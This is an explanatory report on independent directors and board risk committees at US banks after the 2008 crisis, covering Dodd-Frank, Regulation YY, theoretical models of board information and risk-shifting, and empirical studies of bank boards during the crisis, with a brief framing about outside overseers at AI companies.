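# Independent directors and board risk committees at banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and what the evidence predicts for AI safety overseers

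## Independent directors, board risk committees and what the law required of banks after 2008

An independent director is a member of a company's board who is not an employee and has no material business or family tie to the company. A board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee how the company measures, limits and manages risk. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, some American banks had such committees and many did not. In 2010 Congress required them at large, publicly traded bank holding companies. These companies own one or more banks, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises them. The requirement was meant to curb excessive risk-taking by improving board oversight.

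Economists have since tested that expectation on the banks' data, and official investigators have examined several cases in which oversight failed. The findings have some bearing on companies that develop advanced AI, which have begun to give outsiders a similar job, checking the safety decisions of managers who know much more about the product than the outsiders do.

### What a bank's board does, and who counts as independent

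A bank's shareholders elect its board. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the bank's strategy and decides how much risk the bank may take, but it does not run the bank. Most directors have other occupations and meet several times a year. Boards delegate specialized work to committees, typically one each for audit, pay, governance and nominating new directors. A committee can study a question in detail, but the other directors remain responsible for it, because each has a legal duty to be informed about what the board decides.

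At a large bank, the board usually sets its risk policy in a risk appetite statement, which says how much loss the bank is willing to bear. Managers translate the statement into risk limits, which cap exposure or possible loss for the whole firm and for its parts. The Federal Reserve's *SR 21-3*, supervisory guidance for institutions with more than $100 billion in assets, describes an effective board as one that oversees strategy and risk appetite, holds senior managers to account, supports independent risk management and directs the flow of information to itself. This last duty makes directors responsible for requesting the information they need, although they can only request information they know exists.

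Stock exchanges set the usual test of independence. Under the listing rules of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, most companies must have a majority of independent directors, and the board must find that each of them has no relationship with the company that would compromise their judgment. Some ties, such as recent employment at the company or a close relative among its executives, prevent a director from counting as independent whatever the board thinks.

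These tests all examine a director's ties to the bank rather than the director's knowledge. A retired surgeon with no connection to a bank would pass, while a derivatives trader who left that bank two years ago would fail despite understanding its positions far better. Testing for ties makes sense because a director who owes nothing to the managers is freer to refuse them. But such a director arrives knowing little about the bank and learns about it mostly from those managers. Here, "information dependence" means outside overseers' reliance on the people they oversee for information, and most of what follows depends on how serious it is.

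### Why a risk committee is not a second audit committee

Every listed bank already has an audit committee. Stulz's account of what a risk committee adds, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, is based on the kind of number each committee has to check. The audit committee makes sure that the accounting figures are reliable. For a bank that mostly makes ordinary loans, those figures cover much of what the board needs to know, including how much the bank has lent, to whom, and how many borrowers have stopped paying. The figures follow a common rulebook (in the United States, generally accepted accounting principles), and an outside auditor checks them.

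A bank that trades derivatives needs other measures, because last quarter's accounts give little idea of what the bank could lose next week. The best known of these measures is value-at-risk. If *L* is the loss over some period and *α* is a confidence level, value-at-risk is the amount that the loss exceeds with probability 1 − *α*:

P(*L* > VaR) = 1 − *α*

A one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at 99% confidence means that the bank's model estimates a 1% chance of losing more than $50 million on a given day. The figure does not show how much more the bank might lose on such a day. It also depends on the modeler's choices, such as which period of past prices to use. Modelers have no equivalent of the accounting rulebook for making those choices, so two banks with the same positions can report different numbers.

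Other parts of a bank's risk can hardly be expressed in numbers. Two banks with identical limits carry different risks if one enforces its limits and the other lets traders exceed them. The total risk for the whole bank can also look acceptable while one part of the bank holds a dangerous position. Someone on the board therefore has to check how the bank produces its risk figures and whether they cover everything that matters. At a complex bank, this takes more time and expertise than a full board meeting allows, and giving the job to the audit committee could leave it too little time for its own work. At a simple bank, by the same reasoning, a risk committee would largely duplicate the audit committee.

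The figures come from the bank's risk function, which the chief risk officer (CRO) runs. The CRO's staff measure exposures, monitor the limits and report breaches. The CRO is usually the risk committee's main source of information, but is also a member of management. The committee has no routine equivalent of the outside firm that checks the accounts for an audit committee.

### The diagnosis and the statute

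Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to establish what had caused the crisis. In its 2011 report, the commission concluded that a key cause was a dramatic breakdown in governance and risk management at many systemically important institutions, meaning those whose failure would endanger the rest of the financial system. This is the official version of the view that boards had let their banks take risks the boards should have stopped.

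However, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform of financial regulation after the crisis, dates from July 2010, before the commission's conclusion. The committee requirement therefore cannot have rested on that conclusion, although the two share a diagnosis. It does not seem to have rested on statistical evidence either. According to Stulz, legislators apparently presumed that a risk committee would reduce risk-taking, and he and his co-authors know of no scientific evidence from the time that making a bank without a committee set one up would help its owners or the financial system. The requirement was thus closer to a hypothesis than to an established remedy. That alone is not much of a criticism, because legislators seldom have such evidence when they write rules after a crisis, and the idea was reasonable.

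Section 165(h) of the Act directed the Federal Reserve to require a risk committee at every publicly traded bank holding company with at least $10 billion in assets. The restriction to publicly traded companies is a little odd if the aim was to protect the financial system, since the failure of an unlisted bank also hurts depositors and other banks. It fits better with the idea that the problem was corporate governance, with boards failing their shareholders.

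### What Regulation YY requires

The Federal Reserve implemented the statute through Regulation YY, issued in 2014. The regulation's current text for mid-sized holding companies, *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023), requires the committee to approve and periodically review the company's risk-management policies and to oversee the operation of its risk-management framework. The framework must include ways to identify and report risks (including emerging ones), make specific managers and employees responsible for them, keep the risk function independent, and tie risk management to the company's goals and pay.

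The committee must have a written charter that the full board has approved. Risk must be its only business, so a bank cannot simply rename its audit committee. It must report directly to the board, meet at least once a quarter and keep full records of its proceedings, including its risk management decisions. Supervisors can read those records and may notice if the committee is inactive.

The membership rules are thinner than one might expect. At least one member must have experience in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of large, complex financial firms. The chair must be independent, which under the regulation means that the chair:

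- is not an officer or employee of the company and has not been one in the previous three years;
- is not an immediate family member of anyone who is, or was in the last three years, an executive officer there;
- counts as an independent director under securities rules that rely on the exchanges' standards or, at an unlisted company, would meet an exchange's standards.

The statute left the number of independent directors on the risk committee to the Federal Reserve, whose regulation requires only one, the chair. The regulation also requires one member with experience of risk, who could be the same director. These membership rules would allow a bank to fill the remaining seats with directors who are neither independent nor expert, though its supervisors would presumably object.

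The regulation also requires the CRO to have experience of risk at large, complex financial firms. The CRO oversees the setting of firm-wide risk limits, the monitoring of compliance with them and the testing of risk controls. The CRO must report deficiencies and emerging risks to the committee and resolve deficiencies in a timely manner. The CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks, and the CRO reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive.

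The regulation addresses information dependence mainly through the double reporting line, which gives the committee a channel to the risk function that does not pass through the chief executive. How well this works depends on the CRO, who still answers to the chief executive and whose reports partly concern deficiencies the CRO was supposed to fix. The CRO's quarterly report is also the only report the regulation requires the committee to receive. The committee may commission outside reviews or question other staff, but the regulation does not require it to do either.

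The regulation also sets no level of risk. A bank can satisfy every clause of it and take more risk than it did before.

### Which banks the rules cover now

The thresholds have moved several times, and the several sets of rules are easy to confuse.

| Requirement | Original asset threshold | Threshold in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board risk committee | $10 billion (publicly traded companies) | $50 billion |
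| Chief risk officer | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Section 165 standards in general | $50 billion | $250 billion, or $100 billion if the Federal Reserve so decides |
| OCC heightened standards | $50 billion | $50 billion, with $700 billion proposed |

The first version of the committee rule (reproduced in LegalFix's *Risk committee requirement for publicly traded bank holding companies*) covered companies with publicly traded stock and at least $10 billion in assets. They had to comply by July 1, 2015, and those with $50 billion or more had to name a CRO by January 1 of that year, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, four economists' summary of their own study. In May 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the committee threshold to $50 billion. It also raised the general threshold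 for section 165, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes in a March proposal.

The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) updated the regulation to match the new law. It sorted institutions with $100 billion or more in assets into four categories, with the strictest standards for the American banks whose failure would matter most to the global financial system. A separate section of Regulation YY sets the risk committee rule for holding companies of that size. The $50 billion rule now applies whether or not a company is publicly traded, and a company that grows past that threshold has more than two years to comply.

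Regulators have been loosening bank supervision in 2025 and 2026, but so far they have changed other rules more than the risk committee requirement. The version of the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* in force in July 2026 still sets the threshold for the requirement at $50 billion. The amendments to Regulation YY that the Federal Reserve (2026) listed in November concern stress tests, which estimate how a bank's capital would hold up in a severe recession. The threshold may change, however. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported in October that the central bank plans to revise its thresholds so that banks must be bigger before tougher standards apply. On December 1 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, testified that it is developing a proposal to update the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations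 and adjust them every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Because Congress wrote the $50 billion figure for risk committees into the statute, the Federal Reserve probably could not raise it alone for publicly traded companies.

The larger change would come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks rather than the companies that own them. Since 2014 its "heightened standards" have set minimum requirements for risk governance at large banks and for the board's oversight of it. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for these standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, though it could still apply them to a smaller bank whose operations are highly complex or present a heightened risk. The number of banks under the standards would fall from 38 to eight,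 according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026. But in August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, finalized standards that direct examiners toward material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Depending on how examiners apply these new standards, a governance weakness that has not yet cost a bank money may get less attention than before.

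### How fast the committees spread

In 2003, only 20% of publicly traded American banks with more than $10 billion in assets had a board risk committee. The share was above 45% from 2007 on and above 90% from 2014 on. A good part of the increase came before Dodd-Frank, and Stulz notes that most banks the law covered already had a committee when it passed.

Smaller banks also set up risk committees, though the rule did not require them to. Fewer than 3% had one in 2003, and 54.2% had one in 2018. Their boards may have found the committees useful, copied larger banks, or anticipated what examiners would want. The number of banks in the data also fell from 475 to 206 over the period, so some of the rise could reflect which banks remained.

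Because some banks adopted a risk committee by choice and others only when the law required it, researchers can compare the two groups. But the banks that already had a committee in 2006 were larger and more complex than the rest and had thinner capital, so researchers who simply compare banks with and without committees could easily mistake the effect of size or complexity for the effect of the committee. Firms choose their own boards, and whatever drives the choice may also drive the outcome, a problem economists call endogeneity.

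The case for the post-crisis rules depends on three claims, and the evidence has to test each of them:

1. *Independence lowers risk.* The thought is that directors who owe nothing to the managers will stop risks that the managers would like to take. This assumes that the managers want more risk than the directors do.
2. *A risk committee lowers risk.* Directors who spend their time on risk should catch what a full board would miss. Yet a board that trusts its risk figures more might also accept more risk, as Stulz points out, and the economists writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that the requirement had no effect on bank risk.
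3. *Outsiders can learn what they need to know.* Regulation YY relies for this on a quarterly report from the CRO, a direct line to that officer and one experienced member. A director cannot object to a position that never appears in the reports, however independent the director is and however often the committee meets.

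## Theory of why an outside director might not reduce a bank's risk

An independent director may understand a risk and want the bank to take it because the shareholders gain from it. Another director may be ready to object to the risk but not know that it exists. Better reports help only with this lack of information. If the problem is the directors' incentives, better reports may even lead to more risk, because the directors can see more clearly which risks are profitable.

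### When shareholders gain from a bad bet

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100 and owes 92 to depositors, so its shareholders' equity is 8. The government insures the deposits in full, and for simplicity they earn no interest. The managers can choose a safe plan, which will make the assets worth 102 for certain, or a risky plan, which will make them worth 115 or 85 with equal chance.

| | Safe plan | Risky plan if it succeeds | Risky plan if it fails | Risky plan on average |
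| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | 102 | 115 | 85 | 100 |
| Shareholders' equity | 10 | 23 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Insurer's loss | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

The risky plan leaves the assets worth 2 less on average, yet the shareholders are 1.5 better off with it. They keep everything above 92 if the bet succeeds, but lose only their equity if it fails, because the insurer pays the missing 7. The insurer loses 3.5 on average, which equals the shareholders' gain of 1.5 plus the 2 lost in asset value.

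Shareholders can gain from risk-shifting, in which a bank takes more risk because its creditors or the government would bear part of the losses. A director who is loyal to the shareholders votes for it, even if he is independent of the managers. If the managers prefer a safer plan because it protects their jobs, the independent director pushes them to take more risk.

Becht, Bolton and Röell (2011), in *Why Bank Governance is Different*, note that short-term funding normally restrains such bets because uninsured lenders would see the danger and withdraw their money. Deposit insurance removes that restraint. In the late 1980s, for example, troubled American savings and loan associations gambled heavily on junk bonds, which greatly increased the eventual cost to taxpayers. The usual tests of independence do not address this conflict between shareholders and creditors. Because shareholders appoint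 and remove a bank's directors, Becht, Bolton and Röell suggest experimenting with creditors on the board, perhaps through a director nominated by the deposit insurance fund.

The result also depends on how much the shareholders have to lose. With the same two plans but more equity and fewer deposits, the shareholders do better with the safe plan once equity exceeds 11, because they then bear more of the loss. Charter value, which is what the bank's customers and license are worth to the shareholders as long as the bank survives, has a similar effect. If the charter value is *F*, the safe plan is worth 10 + *F* to the shareholders and the risky plan 11.5 + *F*/2, so they prefer the safe plan whenever *F* is more than 3.

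The incentive problem therefore implies that outside directors will raise risk at banks with thin capital and poor prospects, but not necessarily at others. These weak banks are also the most likely to fail.

### A chief executive who tells a strict board less

Even directors who would stop a bad plan might not hear about it. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, modeled what a chief executive would choose to tell the board. In their model, the board advises the CEO and also monitors the CEO by taking over decisions when it disagrees. It does both better when it knows more, and it depends on the CEO for much of what it knows. Telling the board more therefore gets the CEO better advice, but it also raises the risk of losing control, which the CEO dislikes.

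In the model, the firm has to choose a project, which is a number. The best project for the shareholders is *ε*, which nobody knows at the start. The CEO would prefer *ε* − *g*, where *g* measures the conflict of interest, and also gets a private benefit *b* from keeping control of the choice. The CEO knows which set of projects is worth investigating. If the board knows this too, its own inquiry reveals *ε*, and otherwise its inquiry is useless. Let *I*, between 0 and 1, be the board's independence. A more independent board finds it less costly to overrule the CEO, and the probability that it takes control works out as:

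- *I*(*v* + *g*²) if the CEO has shared the information;
- *Ig*² if the board remains uninformed.

Here *v* is the CEO's remaining uncertainty about *ε* after hearing an informed board's advice. (Some uncertainty remains because the board, knowing the CEO's bias, keeps its advice a little vague.) An informed board intervenes more often, by *Iv*, and this difference grows with independence. If *V* is the CEO's uncertainty without useful advice, the CEO shares the information only when

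*V* − *v* ≥ *Iv*(*b* − *v*)

The left side is the value of better advice, and the right side is the added chance of losing control multiplied by the CEO's loss if that happens. That loss is a little less than *b* because an informed board chooses well when it takes over.

Suppose *g* is 1/12, so *V* is 1/12 and *v* is 1/36. A fully independent board then takes control 3.5% of the time if it is informed and 0.7% of the time if it is not. A CEO with a *b* of 2 still shares information with such a board. A CEO with a *b* of 4 does so only if the board's independence is at most about 0.5, and otherwise tells it nothing. The units are arbitrary, and real CEOs can disclose part of what they know, but a modest increase in independence can abruptly deprive the board of its main source of information.

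Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, but not always. Full independence is best if the CEO cares little about control. It can also be best if the CEO cares so much about control that he or she would share information only with a very friendly board, provided that the directors have a fair chance of learning the facts themselves. The case for friendly directors gets weaker as the board gains other sources of information. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence will not improve governance unless boards also get better access to information.

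Adams and Ferreira also consider separating the board's advising and supervising jobs, as German companies do with a management board and a supervisory board. The CEO then talks freely to the advisers and, if control matters enough, tells the supervisors nothing. Making the supervisors fully independent is then best, since it can't make the CEO tell them any less. They compare the audit committee to a supervisory board of this kind. A risk committee fits the comparison less well, because it depends on the chief risk officer (CRO) for information. Strict directors do less harm if the CRO reports frankly, but the same problem returns if the CRO is as guarded with the committee as the CEO would be.

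The model concerns the value of decisions and has no separate measure of risk. An uninformed board makes worse choices, but whether these are also riskier depends on what the CEO wants.

### Directors who leave the investigating to someone else

A board can also stay uninformed when nobody hides anything from it. *A Theory of Corporate Boards with Endogenous Information Collection* (Fluck and Khanna, 2008) models directors who can investigate for themselves but have reasons not to. A board of three, including the CEO, votes on an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each member can work to obtain a signal that is right with probability *q*, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. The work costs the member *α*(*q* − 0.5)², and shareholders design the members' pay to encourage this work.

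The members vote in turn. If the first two agree, the third member does best to copy them, regardless of his or her own signal. Members expect this before the meeting, so they investigate less.

With *α* equal to 1, shareholders who rely on the CEO alone would pay for a signal that is right 75% of the time. With three active members, they would pay for signals that are each right only 62% of the time, because much of the work is duplicated, and the majority would be right about 67% of the time. The active board costs less in total pay, but the savings don't make up for its worse decisions. Fluck and Khanna prove that this holds for every positive *α*, even though the CEO in this version is no better at investigating than anyone else.

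If the CEO can find the facts more easily than the other members and votes first, they copy the CEO's vote and gather no information themselves, no matter how independent they are or how the shareholders pay them. Discussion before the vote makes this worse because each member can rely more on the others' work. Adams and Ferreira, by contrast, treat the CEO's sharing of information as a benefit for which shareholders might accept a less independent board.

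The model leaves out the legal duties and reputations that give real directors other reasons to prepare. A risk committee might also reduce free-riding by making a few named directors responsible for investigating, but the other directors could equally start copying the committee's members.

### Evidence that the cost of information matters

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested whether the value of outside directors depends on how easily they can learn about the firm. To address endogeneity, they used regulations that had forced some companies to add outsiders. Performance then rose at companies where information was easy to get and fell where it was hard to get.

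An earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), describes the method in more detail. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron accounting scandal, required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. The draft compares companies that did not meet this standard in 2000 with companies that already did, and tracks both to 2005. It counts a company as hard for outsiders to learn about if few stock analysts followed it, or if their earnings forecasts disagreed or turned out wrong.

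In the draft's estimates, raising the outsiders' share of the board by ten percentage points increased the return on assets by about 2.9 percentage points at the companies that were easiest for outsiders to learn about, and lowered it by about 3.9 points at those that were hardest. These effects are surprisingly large for roughly one extra outsider on a board of ten, so their direction is probably more reliable than their size. Across all companies they roughly cancelled out, which may be why earlier studies found so little effect.

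If the finding carries over to banks, it is not encouraging. Becht and colleagues argue that banks can take on risk very quickly without directors or outside investors immediately noticing, which would make many banks hard for outsiders to learn about. But the study covers listed companies in general and measures performance, not risk. Its measure of information is also weak for this purpose, because many analysts may follow a bank and forecast its steady earnings accurately while none of them knows about a position that could ruin it.

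### Why a working risk committee might accept more risk

Stulz and his co-authors developed a theory specifically about risk committees. In their theory, even when a board is well informed and serves the shareholders, a committee that makes the risk figures more reliable does not necessarily lower risk.

Suppose a board is willing to bear a loss of $100 million but suspects that the true figure may be one and a half times what its managers report. It will want the reported figure to stay below about $67 million. If a new committee satisfies the board that the figures are sound, the board can let the reported figure rise to $100 million. If the committee finds that the figures are too low, the board will cut back. Whether the committee raises or lowers the bank's risk therefore depends on what it finds, which no one can know in advance.

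Stulz and his co-authors do expect a good committee to reduce *excessive* risk, meaning risk that does not pay the bank enough to be worth taking. They measure this with the Sharpe ratio, which divides a stock's return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its return. The ratio reflects shareholders' returns and does not count the insurer's losses. A committee that served its shareholders perfectly could still approve the risky plan in the example above if those shareholders cared only about their average return.

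A committee can also weaken a board's oversight. Directors who are not on it may stop paying attention to risk, and its members may form a clique that tells the full board less. Directors who spend more of their time on fully independent committees may also have fewer opportunities to question managers, according to *The changing nature of corporate board activity*.

These costs may give a bank good reason to go without a committee, but it may also do so for bad reasons. Stulz and his co-authors consider four explanations.

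| Explanation | Banks likely to lack an effective committee | Expected result of requiring one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholder value: the committee would cost more than it is worth | Small, simple banks with plenty of capital | Added cost, with no reason to expect less risk |
| Entrenchment: a powerful CEO does not want the scrutiny | Banks whose CEO dominates the board | A committee that the CEO also dominates |
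| Rubber-stamping: directors approve whatever managers propose | Banks whose directors have little incentive to investigate | A committee that approves whatever managers propose |
| Learning: the board does not yet know that a committee would help | Banks with no bad experience of risk and few institutional investors | Better oversight, but possibly more risk |

In support of the prediction for entrenchment, Stulz and his co-authors cite several studies in which entrenched CEOs took less risk than CEOs whose interests were closer to the shareholders'. A CEO who wants a quiet life has little reason to take large risks, and a committee is unlikely to demand even more caution.

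None of the four explanations implies that legally requiring a risk committee would reduce risk. Stulz and his co-authors found that risk did not fall at banks forced to adopt one, but this is compatible with all four explanations and does little to show which is right. The requirement would work as Congress hoped only at a bank that was taking more risk than its shareholders wanted, whose board had been wrong to do without a committee, and whose new committee could find out what was going on. Such banks may well exist, but the theory gives no reason to think they are typical.

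### The case for outside directors

These arguments against outside directors are weaker than they may look, because some bad risks also hurt shareholders. Suppose the bank in the first example has a third plan, which makes the assets worth 108 or 88 with equal chance. Equity is then worth 16 or 0, an average of 8, compared with 10 under the safe plan. The insurer loses 2 on average. A CEO whose bonus depends on assets passing 105 may still want this plan. A director who is loyal to shareholders and knows the figures will vote against it, which also protects the insurer. If most dangerous risks at banks are of this kind, independent directors are a sensible remedy even though they do not represent depositors or taxpayers.

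Directors who understand banking are more likely to recognize a plan that would benefit shareholders at the deposit insurer's expense, but their skill could also help them find one. In *Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas tested these two predictions on 572 listed American banks from 2001 to 2014. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors aimed for higher capital ratios and raised capital faster when they were below target. The difference was larger at riskier banks and under closer regulatory scrutiny.

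This is evidence of prudence, and the result held in a test that used the local supply of directors to account for endogeneity. But higher capital alone does not show that a bank took less risk with its assets. A board might want more capital because it plans to hold riskier assets.

Outside directors can also be useful in the information models. Fluck and Khanna find that an active board can be worth having if its members already have expertise, if the CEO's private interests make the CEO's recommendation unreliable, or if discussion among directors greatly improves what they know. In many of their cases, discussion has to cut the cost of gathering information by almost half. In Adams and Ferreira's model, full independence is safest where the board has sources that the CEO does not control. Outside directors should thus do the most good if they are financial experts with their own sources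 of information, at a bank with enough capital and good enough prospects for its shareholders to fear failure. The Dodd-Frank requirement ensures only a small part of these conditions.

### Observations that would favor each theory

A simple correlation between independent boards and bank risk would be limited evidence of whether independent directors reduce risk. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest that the results of many studies are best read as reflecting both how firms select directors and what effect the directors have. Comparing where the correlation is strong and where it is weak is more useful.

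If risk-shifting is the main problem, independent directors should be associated with more risk mostly at banks with thin capital, and financial expertise should strengthen that association. Gilani and colleagues' result is evidence against the prediction about expertise. If CEOs withhold information, independence should do harm where the board has no other source of information and help where it has one, which is roughly the pattern Duchin and colleagues found outside banking. If free-riding is the problem, directors could have got the information by asking, but none of them did. Near-unanimous votes would fit that explanation, but they would also fit a well-run bank whose managers bring only sensible proposals.

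Different data would support each explanation for why a bank has no risk committee. The shareholder value explanation gains support if banks set up committees as they become large and complex, or when their capital is thin. The entrenchment explanation gains support if committees are rarer where the CEO also chairs the board, or where most directors joined after the CEO took office. The learning explanation gains support if committees are more common at banks whose shares fell furthest in an earlier crisis, such as that of 1998. Rubber-stamping is harder to see from outside, because it depends on whether committee members seek information without going through the CEO.

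A large loss at a bank with an independent board is, on its own, consistent with every theory here. The board's papers can help distinguish between them by showing whether the directors saw and approved the position, managers left it out of the reports, or it was in an appendix that no one asked about.

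## Statistical studies of bank boards in the 2007–2008 crisis

The crisis hit some banks much harder than others. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) reports that by January 2008 Citigroup had lost $18 billion on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit), while JPMorgan Chase had lost $1.3 billion. Economists used such differences to test whether boards had mattered. In most studies, they recorded the features of each bank's board and risk function before the crisis, usually at the end of 2006, and checked whether those features predicted how the bank did over the next two years.

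Most of the studies measure a bank's performance by the return on its shares, which shows what shareholders gained or lost. But the post-crisis rules were also meant to protect creditors and the public, and a decision that protects them can lower the share price. The best-known result on independent directors is an example of this.

### Independent boards and the cost of raising capital

Erkens, Hung and Matos studied 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. They counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent. This definition is looser than the stock exchanges' test, since it could include a recently retired executive or the bank's own lawyer. By this measure, the average board was 82% independent.

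From January 2007 to September 2008, the average firm's stock lost 29%. Among similar firms in the same country, those with a share of independent directors ten percentage points higher had returns about 4 percentage points lower.

Erkens and colleagues found no significant link between board independence and risk-taking before the crisis, although the risk-shifting argument predicts that more independent boards would have encouraged more risk. They measured risk by each firm's probability of default within a year, as the rating company Moody's estimated it in December 2006, and by how much the firm's share price moved from week to week between 2004 and 2006. Firms with more institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension plans, did take more risk by both measures, and they also had worse returns.

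Firms with more independent boards raised more money by selling new shares during the crisis. Of the 296 firms, 57 sold new shares, raising 2% of their assets on average. When Erkens and colleagues left those 57 firms out, the gap in returns shrank from 4 points to about 1 and was no longer statistically significant. The loss of significance reflects a smaller estimate as well as a smaller sample.

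Selling shares in a crisis is expensive for existing shareholders because part of the new money protects the creditors. Suppose a bank owes 100, and its assets will be worth either 110 or 80 with equal chance. It sells new shares for 4 and keeps the cash.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets in the good case | 110 | 114 |
| Assets in the bad case | 80 | 84 |
| Creditors receive, on average | 90 | 92 |
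| All shares are worth, on average | 5 | 7 |
| New shareholders' part | 0 | 4 |
| Existing shareholders' part | 5 | 3 |

New investors will pay 4 only if they get shares worth 4, which leaves the existing shareholders with 3, a loss of 2. The creditors gain that 2. If the creditors are insured depositors, the gain goes to the deposit insurer, whose average loss falls from 10 to 8.

In the three days around the announcement of a share sale, the firm's shares fell by about 2.3% more than the market. The price of credit default swaps, which insure against the firm's default, also fell slightly. A share sale can be a sign that more losses are coming, which should raise the price of that insurance, so the extra protection for creditors seems to have outweighed the bad news.

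Erkens and colleagues then matched each of the 57 firms that had raised equity with one that had done equally badly up to that point but had not raised any. During the crisis, 2% of the firms that raised equity left the stock market, compared with 11% of the others. This difference is only suggestive, because it amounts to about one firm compared with six, and a firm can also leave the market through a takeover. Later returns were similar in both groups, perhaps because government rescues also supported firms that had not raised capital.

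Independent boards therefore cost shareholders money in these two years. The same result may count in favor of independent directors on safety, because they do not appear to have taken more risk beforehand and, when losses came, they accepted a lower share price in exchange for a larger capital cushion. Managers and large shareholders often resist that trade-off.

The firms with independent boards also wrote down their assets by more, so they may have raised more capital only because they were in more trouble. Erkens and colleagues still found a link between independence and new equity after controlling for writedowns, although managers have some choice about when to report these. Independent directors may also have insisted on reporting losses sooner, in which case larger writedowns would be a sign of better oversight.

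### Whether independent boards took less risk beforehand

Erkens and colleagues found no link between board independence and risk before the crisis, but other researchers have linked independence to lower risk. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, studied American banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets. Before the crisis, share prices moved less from day to day at firms with more independent boards, though the link was weaker among the larger half of the sample. Minton and colleagues cite Pathan (2009), who found less risk at American bank holding companies with more independent boards between 1997 and 2004, and Faleye and Krishnan (2010), who found that banks with such boards were less likely to lend to high-risk borrowers.

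But share prices before a crisis are a poor guide to the risks that cause it. A bank that held many highly rated mortgage securities could have had a stable share price in 2006 because investors did not yet see the danger. Moody's default estimates share this weakness because they rely partly on share prices. These results are therefore better evidence that independent boards did not seek risks investors could see than that they avoided risks investors missed.

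The evidence on returns is less settled than Erkens and colleagues' result alone suggests. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) also found lower crisis returns at banks with more independent boards, in a sample of 372 mostly small American banks. Returns were about 3 points lower for each ten-point increase in independence, but the link was statistically significant in only some of the tests. The paper also reports that Cornett, McNutt and Tehranian (2010) found better crisis performance at banks with more independent boards, among about 300 listed American banks. Yeh, Chung and Liu (2011) found better performance at large financial institutions with more independent directors on their audit and risk committees. Aebi and colleagues and Cornett and colleagues both studied listed American banks in the same crisis,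 so differences in country or period cannot explain why their results disagree. The link between independence and returns probably depends heavily on which other characteristics the researchers hold constant.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, used a broader measure, a commercial rating of how well a board served shareholders. They compared it with crisis returns at 98 large banks in several countries and found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse. They suggest that these boards had pushed for risks that everyone expected to pay off but that then went wrong. Erkens and colleagues instead attribute the damage to shareholders to decisions made during the crisis. Both explanations could be true, since a board can score well on shareholder rights without having many outsiders.

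*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (2010), an early draft by Aebi and his co-authors, reports Beltratti and Stulz's finding that capital, reliance on deposits and profitability mattered more than governance or regulation to how well banks did. But boards approve how much capital a bank holds. If a good board helps mainly by insisting on more capital, a study that compares only banks with equal capital will miss most of the board's effect.

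### Directors who understood finance

After the crisis, many critics blamed boards for not understanding what their banks were doing. Minton and colleagues counted the independent directors who had financial expertise, using a broad definition that included anyone who had ever worked at a financial institution, in a finance job at another company, as a professional investor, or as an academic in finance, economics, accounting or business. Even so, experts made up only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of the boards had none.

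Banks with more experts on their boards did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance had been the problem. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of experts was associated with a return about 5 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008, when the average bank in the sample lost 40%.

This difference disappeared in the full sample when Minton and colleagues compared banks with similar real estate lending, mortgage securities and deposits, but it remained among the larger half of the banks. There, banks whose boards had ten percentage points more experts had returns about 4 to 5 points lower. Aebi and colleagues counted only current and former executives of banks and insurers as experts, and found a similar difference of about 4 points.

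Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts on their boards had more volatile share prices, and the larger ones had lower capital ratios. Their shares had also performed better in 2006, at least in the full sample. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), the final version of the study, concludes that the experts probably supported more risk-taking. That could have been reasonable from the shareholders' point of view at the time.

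This fits the risk-shifting theory well but is hard to reconcile with Gilani and colleagues' finding that banks with more financial experts aimed for higher capital ratios. Their data run to 2014 and so include several years when directors had seen a crisis and supervisors were demanding more capital. This may explain part of the difference. The definition of an expert also matters. Minton and colleagues mention that Fernandes and Fich (2009), who measured expertise by directors' average years of banking experience, got very different results.

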